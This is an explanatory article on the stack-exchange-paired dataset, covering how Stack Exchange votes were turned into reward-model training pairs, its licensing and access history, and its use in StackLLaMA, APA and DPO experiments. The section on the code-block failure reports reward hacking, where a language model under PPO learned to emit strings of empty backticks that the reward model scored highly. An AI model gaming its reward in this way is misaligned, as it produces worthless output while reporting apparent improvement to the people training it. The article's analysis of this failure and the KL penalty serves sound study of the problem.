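# The stack-exchange-paired dataset: Stack Exchange votes as training data for reward models

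## Before 2023: votes on answers as a substitute for paid preference labels

The stack-exchange-paired dataset is a public collection of millions of pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and users' votes determine which one counts as better. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine learning models and datasets, posted it in March 2023 for training models to predict which answers people prefer.

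### How voting works on Stack Exchange

A user posts a question, and other users post answers, often several. Readers can vote each answer up or down, and an answer's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes. On Stack Overflow, the network's best-known site, which covers programming, an upvote is supposed to mean that a post is useful and well researched, and a downvote that it is wrong, badly researched or unclear. But the same help page that gives these definitions also recommends upvoting to thank an author for their effort, so even by the site's own account a vote is not purely a judgement of quality.

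Stack Overflow historically limited voting to users with enough reputation points, which they earn when others like their posts. An upvote required 15 points and a downvote 125, a rule the site relaxed only in late 2025 with "free votes" for newcomers (Stack Overflow, 2025). Downvoting an answer also takes one point from the voter and two from the author, while a reader who ignores a mediocre answer loses no points. An answer with zero net votes may therefore be mediocre or just unread.

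The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted, which means that it worked for them personally, according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*. Many askers never come back to accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, most of the network's sites, though not Stack Overflow, also put the accepted answer at the top of the page, where more people will read it and can vote on it. Acceptance is therefore a different kind of evidence from votes, because it comes from one person who had the problem and probably tried the solution, whereas most voters did neither.

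### Reward models and the pairwise loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare two answers and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. They then tune a language model to write answers that score well.

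Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model was a language model that could already write summaries, with an extra layer on top that outputs the number. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the pairwise loss. If $r_j$ is the reward of the better answer and $r_k$ the reward of the worse one, then

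$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_j - r_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the first answer is the better one. Suppose the better answer gets a reward of 3 and the worse one gets 2. The gap is 1, the probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. With equal rewards, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the worse answer one point higher, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

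This formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The label also records only which answer won, not by how much, so the loss treats a pair with 300 votes and 2 the same as a pair with 3 votes and 2.

### What paid comparisons cost

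Labeling took a lot of work in the summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. They hired labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling firms, trained them with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The training set took thousands of labeler hours. With this supervision, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves. But each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percent.

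Part of the trouble is that a choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's follow-up on book-length texts, contrasts this with the "potentially thousands" of bits in a summary that a person writes from scratch. In that study, a labeler took 10 to 15 minutes to make a set of three comparisons, about as long as it took to write one summary.

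Later projects reported what human labels cost. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commissioning one human-labeled sample costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers.

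Now take the 5.8 million Stack Exchange pairs that Anthropic assembled in 2021. At $1.30 apiece they would cost about $7.5 million. At ten cents they would still cost $580,000, and a team working at the Skywork pace would need at least 37 years. Votes cost nothing, because users had already cast them for their own reasons. (The comparison looks different today. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that language models can write and label a pair for one or two cents.)

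### Preference model pre-training

The AI developer Anthropic was the first to use votes for this purpose on a large scale. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted reward models, which they call preference models, that could learn from small sets of expensive human judgements. After a model had learned to predict text in the ordinary way, they added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which it trained on millions of cheap public pairs. The model then trained on the thousands or tens of thousands of pairs that represented the real task.

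To get pairs out of Stack Exchange they first gave each answer a score. In their wording it is $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$ rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer, with a score of −1 where the number of upvotes is negative. A count of upvotes cannot be negative, so "upvotes" here has to mean net votes. The fixed value is needed because the logarithm does not exist once net votes fall to −1. The formula gives these vote scores:

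| Net votes | Score if not accepted | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 90 to 180 | 7 | 8 |

Askell and colleagues do not explain why they use a logarithm, but there is a good case for it. Skeet (2009), a Stack Overflow user, observed in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* that once one answer has a couple of votes and its neighbor has none, more people read the first and it gathers more votes. Skeet also noticed "sympathy" upvotes for answers that had fallen below zero. If votes attract more votes in this way, the difference between 100 votes and 150 probably reflects exposure more than quality, and a scale on which each doubling counts as one step is more sensible than the raw count.

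The logarithm has a narrower effect in practice than this suggests. The pairwise loss ignores the size of a gap, and taking a logarithm never changes which of two answers has more votes, so the effect comes through the rounding. Askell and colleagues drew two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair. An answer with 90 votes and one with 180 both score 7, so they never form a pair unless one of them is accepted. At the low end of the scale, a single vote is enough to pair an answer with one that has none. The logarithm also makes the asker's acceptance of an answer worth roughly a doubling of its votes. An accepted answer with 3 votes scores higher than an unaccepted one with 4, the same as one with 10, and lower than one with 11.

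Stack Exchange was the largest of three sources, making up about 70 percent of the combined data, which the paper calls the "Mix". Reddit supplied 1.1 million training pairs, in which the comment with more upvotes counted as better. Wikipedia's edit history supplied 1.4 million, in which the text an editor restored after suspected vandalism counted as better than the vandalized text.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on seven tasks that had little to do with the pre-training data. One used the paid summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, another (HellaSwag) involved choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event, and the other five covered moral judgements. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training on the Mix significantly improved accuracy for models above roughly one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but had no visible effect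 on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. The paper reports these gains as curves and does not state an average. Each of the three sources also helped when used alone.

That is decent evidence that something in the votes carries over to other tasks, but none of the seven tasks tested whether highly voted answers are good. WorldPM, a later project, applied the same idea at a larger scale.

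Some of the researchers were surprised that pre-training worked better when they discarded the ranking. In a step they called binarization, they replaced every pair in which answer A had beaten answer B with two new pairs. One contained A twice, once with the label GOOD in front and once with BAD, and the GOOD version was marked as better. The other did the same with B, but the BAD version was marked as better. The model then only had to learn which label fitted each text, rather than place A above B on a common scale. Averaged over the tasks, binarized pre-training beat ranked pre-training by 5 percent in accuracy with 500 fine-tuning pairs and by 2 percent with 5,000, though the results varied considerably between tasks.

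Their explanation is that a model that has learned Stack Exchange's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn a different one, which is hard. They tested this with 676 meaningless two-letter symbols in a random order. They pre-trained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Models pre-trained on versions with more swaps needed more fine-tuning data, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no pre-training. A model pre-trained only to separate the top half of the order from the bottom half did about as well as one pre-trained on a moderately scrambled order. Binarization therefore seems to be worse than a ranking that matches the final task, but better than one that conflicts with it.

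Training with the pairwise loss alone helped when fine-tuning data was very scarce, but with more data the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. The gains appeared once Askell and colleagues added a second loss that trained the model to reproduce the better text word by word. They suspect that a model trained with only the pairwise loss learns trivial cues, such as length, that happen to correlate with being the better text.

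People write both answers in a Stack Exchange pair, whereas in RLHF the reward model has to score text from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, lists the need for preferences over the trained model's own output as one of the two main challenges of preference data. Askell and colleagues also tried a partial remedy on the Reddit data by replacing the losing comment in each pair with a model-written one. The new pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summarization, but the results were mixed on the moral judgements. The researchers guess that the first two tasks benefited because they contain model-written text themselves.

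Like the 2021 experiments, the paired dataset uses votes as preference data, but it keeps ranked pairs rather than binarizing them. The dataset's description, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, lists two responses per row, `response_j` and `response_k`, "where j was rated better than k". This is a reasonable choice for a reward model that will only judge answers to Stack Exchange questions, since it won't have to learn a second ranking that conflicts with the first. For a reward model meant to judge anything else, the 2021 experiments favor binarizing. Every one of those experiments also trained the model first on votes and then on comparisons or labels made for the task at hand.

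## March 2023: how the pairs were made and under what licence

The paired dataset comes from the Stack Exchange data dump, a set of XML files in which the company behind the network publishes its users' posts and votes. Until 2024 anyone could download the dump from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Nathan Lambert and three colleagues at Hugging Face used it to make the source dataset, `stack-exchange-preferences`, which holds questions with all their scored answers. Von Werra, also at Hugging Face, then made the paired dataset from theirs.

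### From the data dump to pairs

The source dataset has 10.8 million examples, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025), which trained a model on the dataset, says that each answer is listed with its upvote count and that the accepted answer is labelled. The same paper reports that Lambert and colleagues kept only questions with "more than two answers", although two would be enough for a pair. The source dataset also includes a preference score for each answer, which *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses directly.

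Hugging Face lists four steps from there to the paired dataset. Von Werra first converted the posts from HTML, the markup language of web pages, to Markdown with the Python tool `markdownify`. Markdown marks links, headings and code with a few punctuation characters instead of tags, so a model has less markup to process.

The second step was to pair the answers. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to the company's library for tuning language models, explains that the answers' scores show which one in each pair users preferred.

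Von Werra then limited each question to ten pairs. A question with $n$ answers has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so without a limit, one question with 30 answers would count as much in training as 435 questions with two answers each. *StackLlama*, the tutorial for which von Werra made the dataset, gives much the same reason, noting that some questions have dozens of answers. The limit only affects questions with six or more answers, because five answers make exactly ten pairs.

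The last step was to shuffle all the rows, so that neighboring rows no longer come from the same question. This helps with training but makes proper testing harder. The same answer can appear in several pairs, so randomly splitting the shuffled rows will probably put some answers in both the training set and the test set. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* avoids this by splitting the questions before forming any pairs. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, assign each pair to training or testing by a code computed from its question and both answers. This keeps identical pairs together, but two different pairs from one question can still be split between the training and test sets.

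### Columns, size and splits

Each row has six columns. *stack-exchange-sample10000*, a 10,000-row dataset in the same format, gives their types:

| Column | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `qid` | integer | number of the question |
| `question` | text | the question |
| `date` | text | one date for the whole row |
| `metadata` | list of text strings | details of where the row comes from |
| `response_j` | text | the better-rated answer |
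| `response_k` | text | the worse-rated answer |

Other software often uses different names for the three main columns. For example, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._stack_exchange_paired*, part of a library for fine-tuning language models, maps them to "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected".

The dataset has about 31.3 million rows. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 31,284,837, which fits the range of 10 to 100 million on the dataset's page. This figure is not fully reliable, because the paper cites the source dataset and elsewhere gives "over 3,000K", apparently a tenfold error. Krishnan and colleagues had 26.8 million Stack Exchange pairs available, and the other 4.5 million were probably set aside for evaluation.

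The dataset has 31.3 million pairs for 10.8 million questions, or about 2.9 pairs per question. That average is far below the limit of ten, so the limit probably affects only a minority of questions. The dataset is more than five times the size of Anthropic's 2021 set, which had one pair per question.

The rows sit in four folders, named after what they are for:

- `finetune` is for teaching a language model to answer questions in the first place.
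- `reward` is for training the reward model.
- `rl` supplies questions for reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them.
- `evaluation` is for testing.

ArmelR's related dataset, *stack-exchange-instruction*, has the same four folders. The file history of *stack-exchange-paired* (2023), which is under von Werra's user name, lvwerra, shows a change to the `rl` folder on March 13, 2023, with the note "new splits".

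### A question with six answers

Suppose a question has six answers, and the asker accepted the third. The 2021 formula gives them these vote scores:

| Answer | Net votes | Accepted | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | no | 3 |
| B | 8 | no | 3 |
| C | 3 | yes | 3 |
| D | 1 | no | 1 |
| E | 0 | no | 0 |
| F | −2 | no | −1 |

Six answers make 15 possible pairs. A, B and C all score 3, so the three pairs among them are ties. Twelve pairs are left, and nine of these compare A, B or C with D, E or F. The ten-pair limit then removes two of the twelve.

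Hugging Face's description of the dataset does not mention ties. If `response_j` must have the better score, the formula implies that ties were left out. Askell and colleagues also excluded ties in 2021, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* excludes them from the source dataset.

Small changes to the scoring rule produce different pairs. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on the paired dataset, and their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, prints a version of the formula that gives −1 to answers with zero net votes as well as to those below zero. With that version, E and F also tie, leaving 11 pairs. *WorldPM* (2025) uses no logarithm and counts acceptance as one extra upvote. The six answers then score 10, 8, 4, 1, 0 and −2, so there are no ties, and the accepted answer ranks below both A and B.

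### What the pairs leave out

The rows do not include the size of the vote gap. The ordinary pairwise loss ignores it anyway, but there are versions that use it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how to add a margin $m$, computed from the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_j - r_k - m).$$

With a larger margin, the better answer's reward has to exceed the other's by more before the loss becomes small. The paired dataset has no score columns, so anyone who wants a margin has to get the scores from the source dataset.

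It is not clear how much the size of the vote difference matters. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), which collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, got its best results with a margin equal to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' votes. A pair with 300 and 2 votes gets a margin of 2.18, and a pair with 3 and 2 votes gets 0.18. *WorldPM*, however, sorted pairs into four groups by vote difference, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and found that the size of the difference had no effect on preference performance. That is fairly good news for the paired dataset, because pairs separated by one or two votes look least trustworthy.

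The pairs also lose the distinction between accepted and upvoted answers. Acceptance goes into the score before von Werra forms the pairs, and the finished row has no label for it. When C ranks above D in the example, the row doesn't show whether that is due to readers' upvotes or the asker's acceptance. A researcher who wants to give askers' judgments more or less weight than other readers' again needs the source dataset.

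The dataset excludes questions with only one answer, since they cannot form a pair, and questions whose answers all have the same score. The single-answer questions probably include many good answers, because users have little reason to write a second answer when the first solves the problem completely.

### The licence

Stack Exchange users license their posts under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), a standard public licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell a work if they credit its author and pass on the same freedoms. The licence version depends on the posting date. According to the licence notes in *Stack Exchange data dump*, a volunteer-maintained copy of the dump on Hugging Face, version 2.5 covers contributions from before April 8, 2011, version 3.0 covers those from then until May 1, 2018, and version 4.0 covers everything later.

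People who pass the data on tend to simplify its licensing. The Internet Archive's page for the dump described all user content as CC BY-SA 4.0, as DevClass, a news site for software developers, noted in 2023. Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the page for the StackLLaMA reward model, also mentions only 4.0. The paired dataset's description states no licence, but the terms still apply because they cover the posts wherever they are copied. The `date` column doesn't always show which version applies, because it gives one date for three texts, and a question from 2010 may have an answer from 2019.

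Anyone who republishes the pairs has to name the authors where names are available, link to the source and the licence, and mention any changes, such as the conversion to Markdown. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has said the site's terms require developers to credit the site and the users who wrote the posts, according to *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data*.

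The `metadata` column is probably not enough to credit the authors properly. It holds one list of strings for the whole row, and no column gives the author or ID of either answer. Even if one of the strings is a link to the question's page, a reader would have to search that page for the matching text, and users can edit or delete their answers later. Under version 4.0, a link to a page with the required information can count as credit where that is reasonable, so a link would be a partial defense. But it would not be hard to do better. The sample record in `stackexchange-all`, a 2026 dataset by the user raj2708, includes the question's address, the answer's ID and a licence field, though that field also says 4.0.

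Under the share-alike condition, anyone who publishes an adapted version of the posts has to release it under the same licence or a compatible one, without adding restrictions. A cleaned or translated edition of the paired dataset would therefore normally have to be CC BY-SA as well.

It is unsettled whether this condition also covers a model trained on the posts. Share-alike applies to adaptations, which are new works that take enough from the old one to need the copyright holder's permission. A model consists of numbers, and a reward model can only output another number, so it cannot show anyone a post. That is a good reason not to call it an adaptation. The case is harder for a language model, which may have memorized some of the answers. Hugging Face's page for the reward model warns of answers copied "verbatim" and says that tracing outputs back to their sources needs more research.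 (The warning fits the language models trained alongside it better, since a reward model writes nothing.)

If a country's law allows training on public text without permission, as fair use may in the United States, the developer doesn't need the licence to train on it, and the licence's conditions don't apply.

Hugging Face released the reward model under BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a licence that forbids certain uses. CC BY-SA does not allow such extra restrictions, so this choice is consistent with CC BY-SA only if the share-alike condition does not apply to the model.

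### Access to the data dump since 2023

The dump became harder to get soon after von Werra used it. In March 2023, the month the paired dataset appeared, Stack Exchange switched off the automatic upload to the Internet Archive without announcing it. Chandrasekar said publicly that the company would start charging AI developers for data, and argued that training on the site's posts broke its terms because the developers gave no credit.

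When users asked why the June release was missing, Jody Bailey, a Stack Overflow executive, replied that the company had stopped the dump "until we could put guardrails in place". DevClass reported that Bailey wanted to end access for organizations that hoped to profit from the community's work, but keep it for individuals. After protests, the releases resumed on June 14, according to the *Stack Exchange* page of Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites.

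*The data dump diversion* (2023), a blog post from that month, argued that Stack Overflow had confused authors' right to credit under the licence with the money that someone can make from their posts. It also argued that charging for data was a poor solution to missing credit, since some AI search products could already credit their sources. This seems right, because paying Stack Overflow does not put an author's name next to an answer.

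A more lasting change came on July 12, 2024, when the company stopped publishing the dump on the Internet Archive and moved it to a settings page that requires a login. The last official release on the Archive had appeared that April. To download the file, users must now declare that they want it for their own use and for projects that "do not include training a large language model". If they pass it on for such training, the company may refuse them future downloads. According to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, the company's main reason was to make language model providers follow its guidelines on "socially responsible AI". In *Ongoing community data protection* (2024), Stack Overflow added that AI summaries of search results could cut off traffic and attribution.

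Users also had to download each site's data separately. Journeyman Geek, a moderator who had seen earlier versions of the plan, called the new process "a series of potholes and speedbumps" rather than a brick wall, in a comment on *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*. Others were angrier. In *Save the data dump*, a protest posted on one of the network's sites, a user accused the company of protecting its revenue while still selling the same data to AI companies. Stack Overflow does sell access to the data. It advertises OverflowAPI, a subscription service that gives access to its public dataset for training language models, and names Google Cloud and OpenAI as partners.

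The declaration does little to prevent redistribution, because the only penalty it mentions is the loss of future downloads and the posts are still under CC BY-SA, which allows anyone to share them. Volunteers now re-upload the data after each release. In *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), Stack Exchange Community put 91.6 gigabytes back on the Internet Archive as an unofficial replacement for the official version. The volunteers' copy on Hugging Face later included posts up to March 31, 2026.

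According to the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026), the official dump of June 2025 contained made-up entries as watermarks, which can help trace a leaked copy. The volunteers had found none in the December dump when they uploaded it. Anyone who wants to repeat von Werra's work with three more years of posts can still get the data, but should remove any fake entries before forming pairs.

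## 2023 and after: StackLLaMA and the other training examples

Von Werra made the paired dataset for StackLLaMA, a worked example of RLHF that Hugging Face published on April 5, 2023. Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and five colleagues, including von Werra, tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer Stack Exchange questions. They added the code to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, so that others could run the same steps on their own data.

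The work had three stages, each with its own folder in the dataset: supervised fine-tuning, training a copy of the fine-tuned model as a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

### Fitting the model on one chip

Memory was the first obstacle. Hugging Face calculated that ordinary training needs 2 bytes for each parameter and another 8 for the optimizer, which keeps running averages to decide how to adjust the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 70 gigabytes. Training must also store intermediate results, so it does not fit on an A100, a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

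Beeching and colleagues stored the original weights in one byte each, which takes 7 gigabytes, and did not train them at all. Instead they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small extra matrices alongside the original ones. For a weight matrix $W$, a grid of numbers inside the model, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ alone. One attention matrix in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, the two small matrices have 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1 percent as many. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much weight the addition gets. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for the whole setup is 1.2 to 1.4 gigabytes per billion parameters, so 8 to 10 gigabytes for this model.

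### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, as in its original training, but on examples of the target task. Every example in StackLLaMA follows the template `Question: <Query>`, then a blank line, then `Answer: <Response>`. The later stages use the same template, so the reward model never scores text in an unfamiliar layout.

StackLLaMA uses packing to handle questions and answers of different lengths. The code joins many texts end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into pieces of equal length. This avoids the computation wasted by the usual method of padding the short texts. The cuts split some answers in two, but that hardly matters with more than 10 million examples.

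The adapters at this stage had $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, and training ran for a few thousand steps. The team then merged the adapters into the original weights so that the next stages could start from a single model. Because of LLaMA's licence, they published only the adapters, and users had to get the base model from Meta.

### The reward model

The team trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs, about 0.3 percent of the dataset, and held back another 50,000 for testing. They went through the training pairs once, in batches of four, using the pairwise loss and smaller adapters than before ($r = 8$, with $\alpha$ still 32).

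Guessing would get 50 percent of the test pairs right. Hugging Face's guide does not give the reward model's accuracy, but the test set is large enough to detect even a slight advantage over guessing. If the pairs were independent, a guesser's score would rarely differ from 50 percent by more than half a percentage point.

### PPO and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model according to the scores its answers receive. The reward model scores a whole answer, whereas the language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each token: how much better things turned out than expected at that point in the text. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, it then maximizes

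$$\min\{\rho\,\text{Adv},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\text{Adv}\}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model now gives token $a$ after the text $s$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio $\rho$ between its two limits. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common value, raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its old value brings no further benefit in training until the model writes new answers.

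That limits each update, but thousands of small updates can still carry the model a long way. So the team also subtracted a penalty from the reward $r$ of each answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm, averaged over the answers the tuned model writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that the tuned model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the reference model is loses about 0.7 points.

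With LoRA, this comparison doesn't require a second full copy of the model in memory. The two models share the same base weights, and the code gets the reference model by leaving out the adapters.

### The code-block failure

Beeching and colleagues went through many failed runs before they had a model to present. In some runs, according to *StackLlama*, the reward suddenly rose sharply while the answers turned into repetitions of three backticks, the Markdown mark that opens and closes a code block. Answers with code blocks usually rank higher on Stack Exchange, and the reward model had learned to score them higher. PPO then trained the language model to output the backticks alone, because they raised the reward even without code between them.

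Askell and colleagues had suspected in 2021 that a model trained only with the pairwise loss picks up cues of this kind. People don't normally post answers made of backticks, so the pairs gave the reward model little chance to learn to score such answers lower.

The KL penalty discourages the trick because the reference model, which was trained on real answers, would almost never write such a string. If the string earns 4 points more than a proper answer, but the tuned model is $10^{20}$ times as likely to write it as the reference model, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 4.6 points, which outweighs the gain. The team saw the failure fairly rarely and expected the penalty to counteract it in general. That isn't guaranteed, since half the $\beta$ would give a penalty of only 2.3 points. Language models also tend to continue a repetition once it has started, so after the first few marks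 each further one probably adds little to the penalty.

A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that the answers are improving. The StackLLaMA tutorial calls the trained model "just the first step" and tells readers to compare its answers with those of other models. StackLLaMA does show that the whole pipeline, from votes to a tuned language model, runs with methods that fit on a single chip. Hugging Face's page for the reward model likewise presents the project as a demonstration that a model can follow a target behavior, in this case writing answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated highly.

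### PPO against two alternatives

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues used the paired dataset for research on the last stage. They wanted to replace PPO, which they considered unstable and wasteful of samples, with their own method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA). It starts from the fact that the best possible trade-off between advantage and KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)\,\exp(\text{Adv}/\lambda).$$

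The target takes the model's initial probabilities and raises those of tokens with a high advantage. A small $\lambda$ allows large changes. APA trains the model to match this target directly, by minimizing the squared difference between the model's log probabilities and the target's.

The third method in the comparison, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), raises the probability of the tokens the model has just generated, weighting each by $\exp(\text{Adv}/\lambda)$. Its target also changes each round, because each round starts from the previous round's model instead of the initial one.

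The researchers trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA on eight A100 chips, took the data for all three training stages from the paired dataset, and limited answers to 128 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for APA but to 1 for AWR, because AWR's loss exploded at 0.1. This probably happened because AWR weights each token by the exponential of its advantage divided by $\lambda$. A token with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$, compared with 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$.

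Zhu and colleagues then adjusted the settings until all three methods reached a similar KL divergence from the initial model, and compared the rewards. APA quickly reached a higher reward than the other two. AWR was somewhat unstable with every group of settings they tried. Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare answers from pairs of models, with the better-rated human answer as a reference. APA beat both PPO and plain supervised fine-tuning. The paper shows the rewards, KL divergences and win rates only in graphs, without stating the numbers.

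Matching the KL divergence makes this a reasonably fair comparison, since any method can get more reward by drifting further from the starting model. For example, in the group's separate test on a 125-million-parameter model, using human-labeled conversations from Anthropic, PPO without the KL penalty reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much higher KL divergence.

The rewards on Stack Exchange are weaker evidence than the GPT-4 comparisons, because they come from the same reward model that the methods were trained to score well on. But the GPT-4 comparisons did not include AWR. Also, 128 tokens is about 100 words, which is too short for many good Stack Exchange answers. The experiment is a useful test of algorithms, but it can't show whether votes are good training data, because every method learned from the same votes.

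### DPO and Stack-Llama-2

PPO, AWR and APA all need a reward model to score new answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and five colleagues introduced in 2023, does without one. For whole answers, the ideal trade-off between reward and KL penalty has the same form as APA's target:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

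$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, and the pairwise loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. That leaves the DPO loss, in which $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one:

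$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the pairwise loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's output. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the first logarithm to 2 and lowers the second to −8, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the two answers 3 and 2.

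The paired dataset already has the columns DPO needs. The `question` column is the prompt $x$, `response_j` is the chosen answer $y^+$, and `response_k` is the rejected answer $y^-$.

Hugging Face trained *Stack-Llama-2* this way, starting from Llama 2 7B, Meta's successor to LLaMA. It first fine-tuned the model on the `finetune` folder, then ran DPO on the `rl` folder, with the fine-tuned model as the reference and the same template as before. StackLLaMA used only the questions from the `rl` folder, but DPO also uses the two human answers and generates no new text during training. This removes the reward model that PPO had exploited and much of the computation.

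DPO typically works more by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen ones more likely, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a page of the TRL documentation. This is a drawback when training on votes, because a rejected answer in the paired dataset may be perfectly good and have only one vote fewer than the chosen one. The same page lists a "robust" version of the loss for data in which some labels are wrong, with a setting for the share of labels the user expects to be reversed. That seems sensible to try on votes, although nobody knows the right share for Stack Exchange.

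As with StackLLaMA, the published model is a demonstration. Its page warns of incorrect or misleading answers and gives no test results.

The dataset's loader in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, also uses the `rl` folder by default. An early torchtune settings file, *7B_lora_dpo_single_device.yaml*, made the dataset the default for DPO on Llama 2 7B, with $\beta = 0.1$ and LoRA matrices of rank 8. With the file unchanged, training stops after 1,000 steps of 64 pairs each, for a total of 64,000 pairs, or about 0.2 percent of the dataset.

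### The examples in 2026

TRL no longer includes the StackLLaMA scripts. They were in a folder for research projects, which the documentation described as "less maintained". In *trl-4-dnd*, a copy of the library uploaded by vishaljoshi24, that folder has subfolders for both StackLLaMA and Stack-Llama-2. *Remove obsolete research_projects directory*, a change by the developers behroozazarkhalili and Gallouédec that removed 2,316 lines, then deleted the whole folder from TRL but left the written StackLLaMA guide in the documentation's menu.

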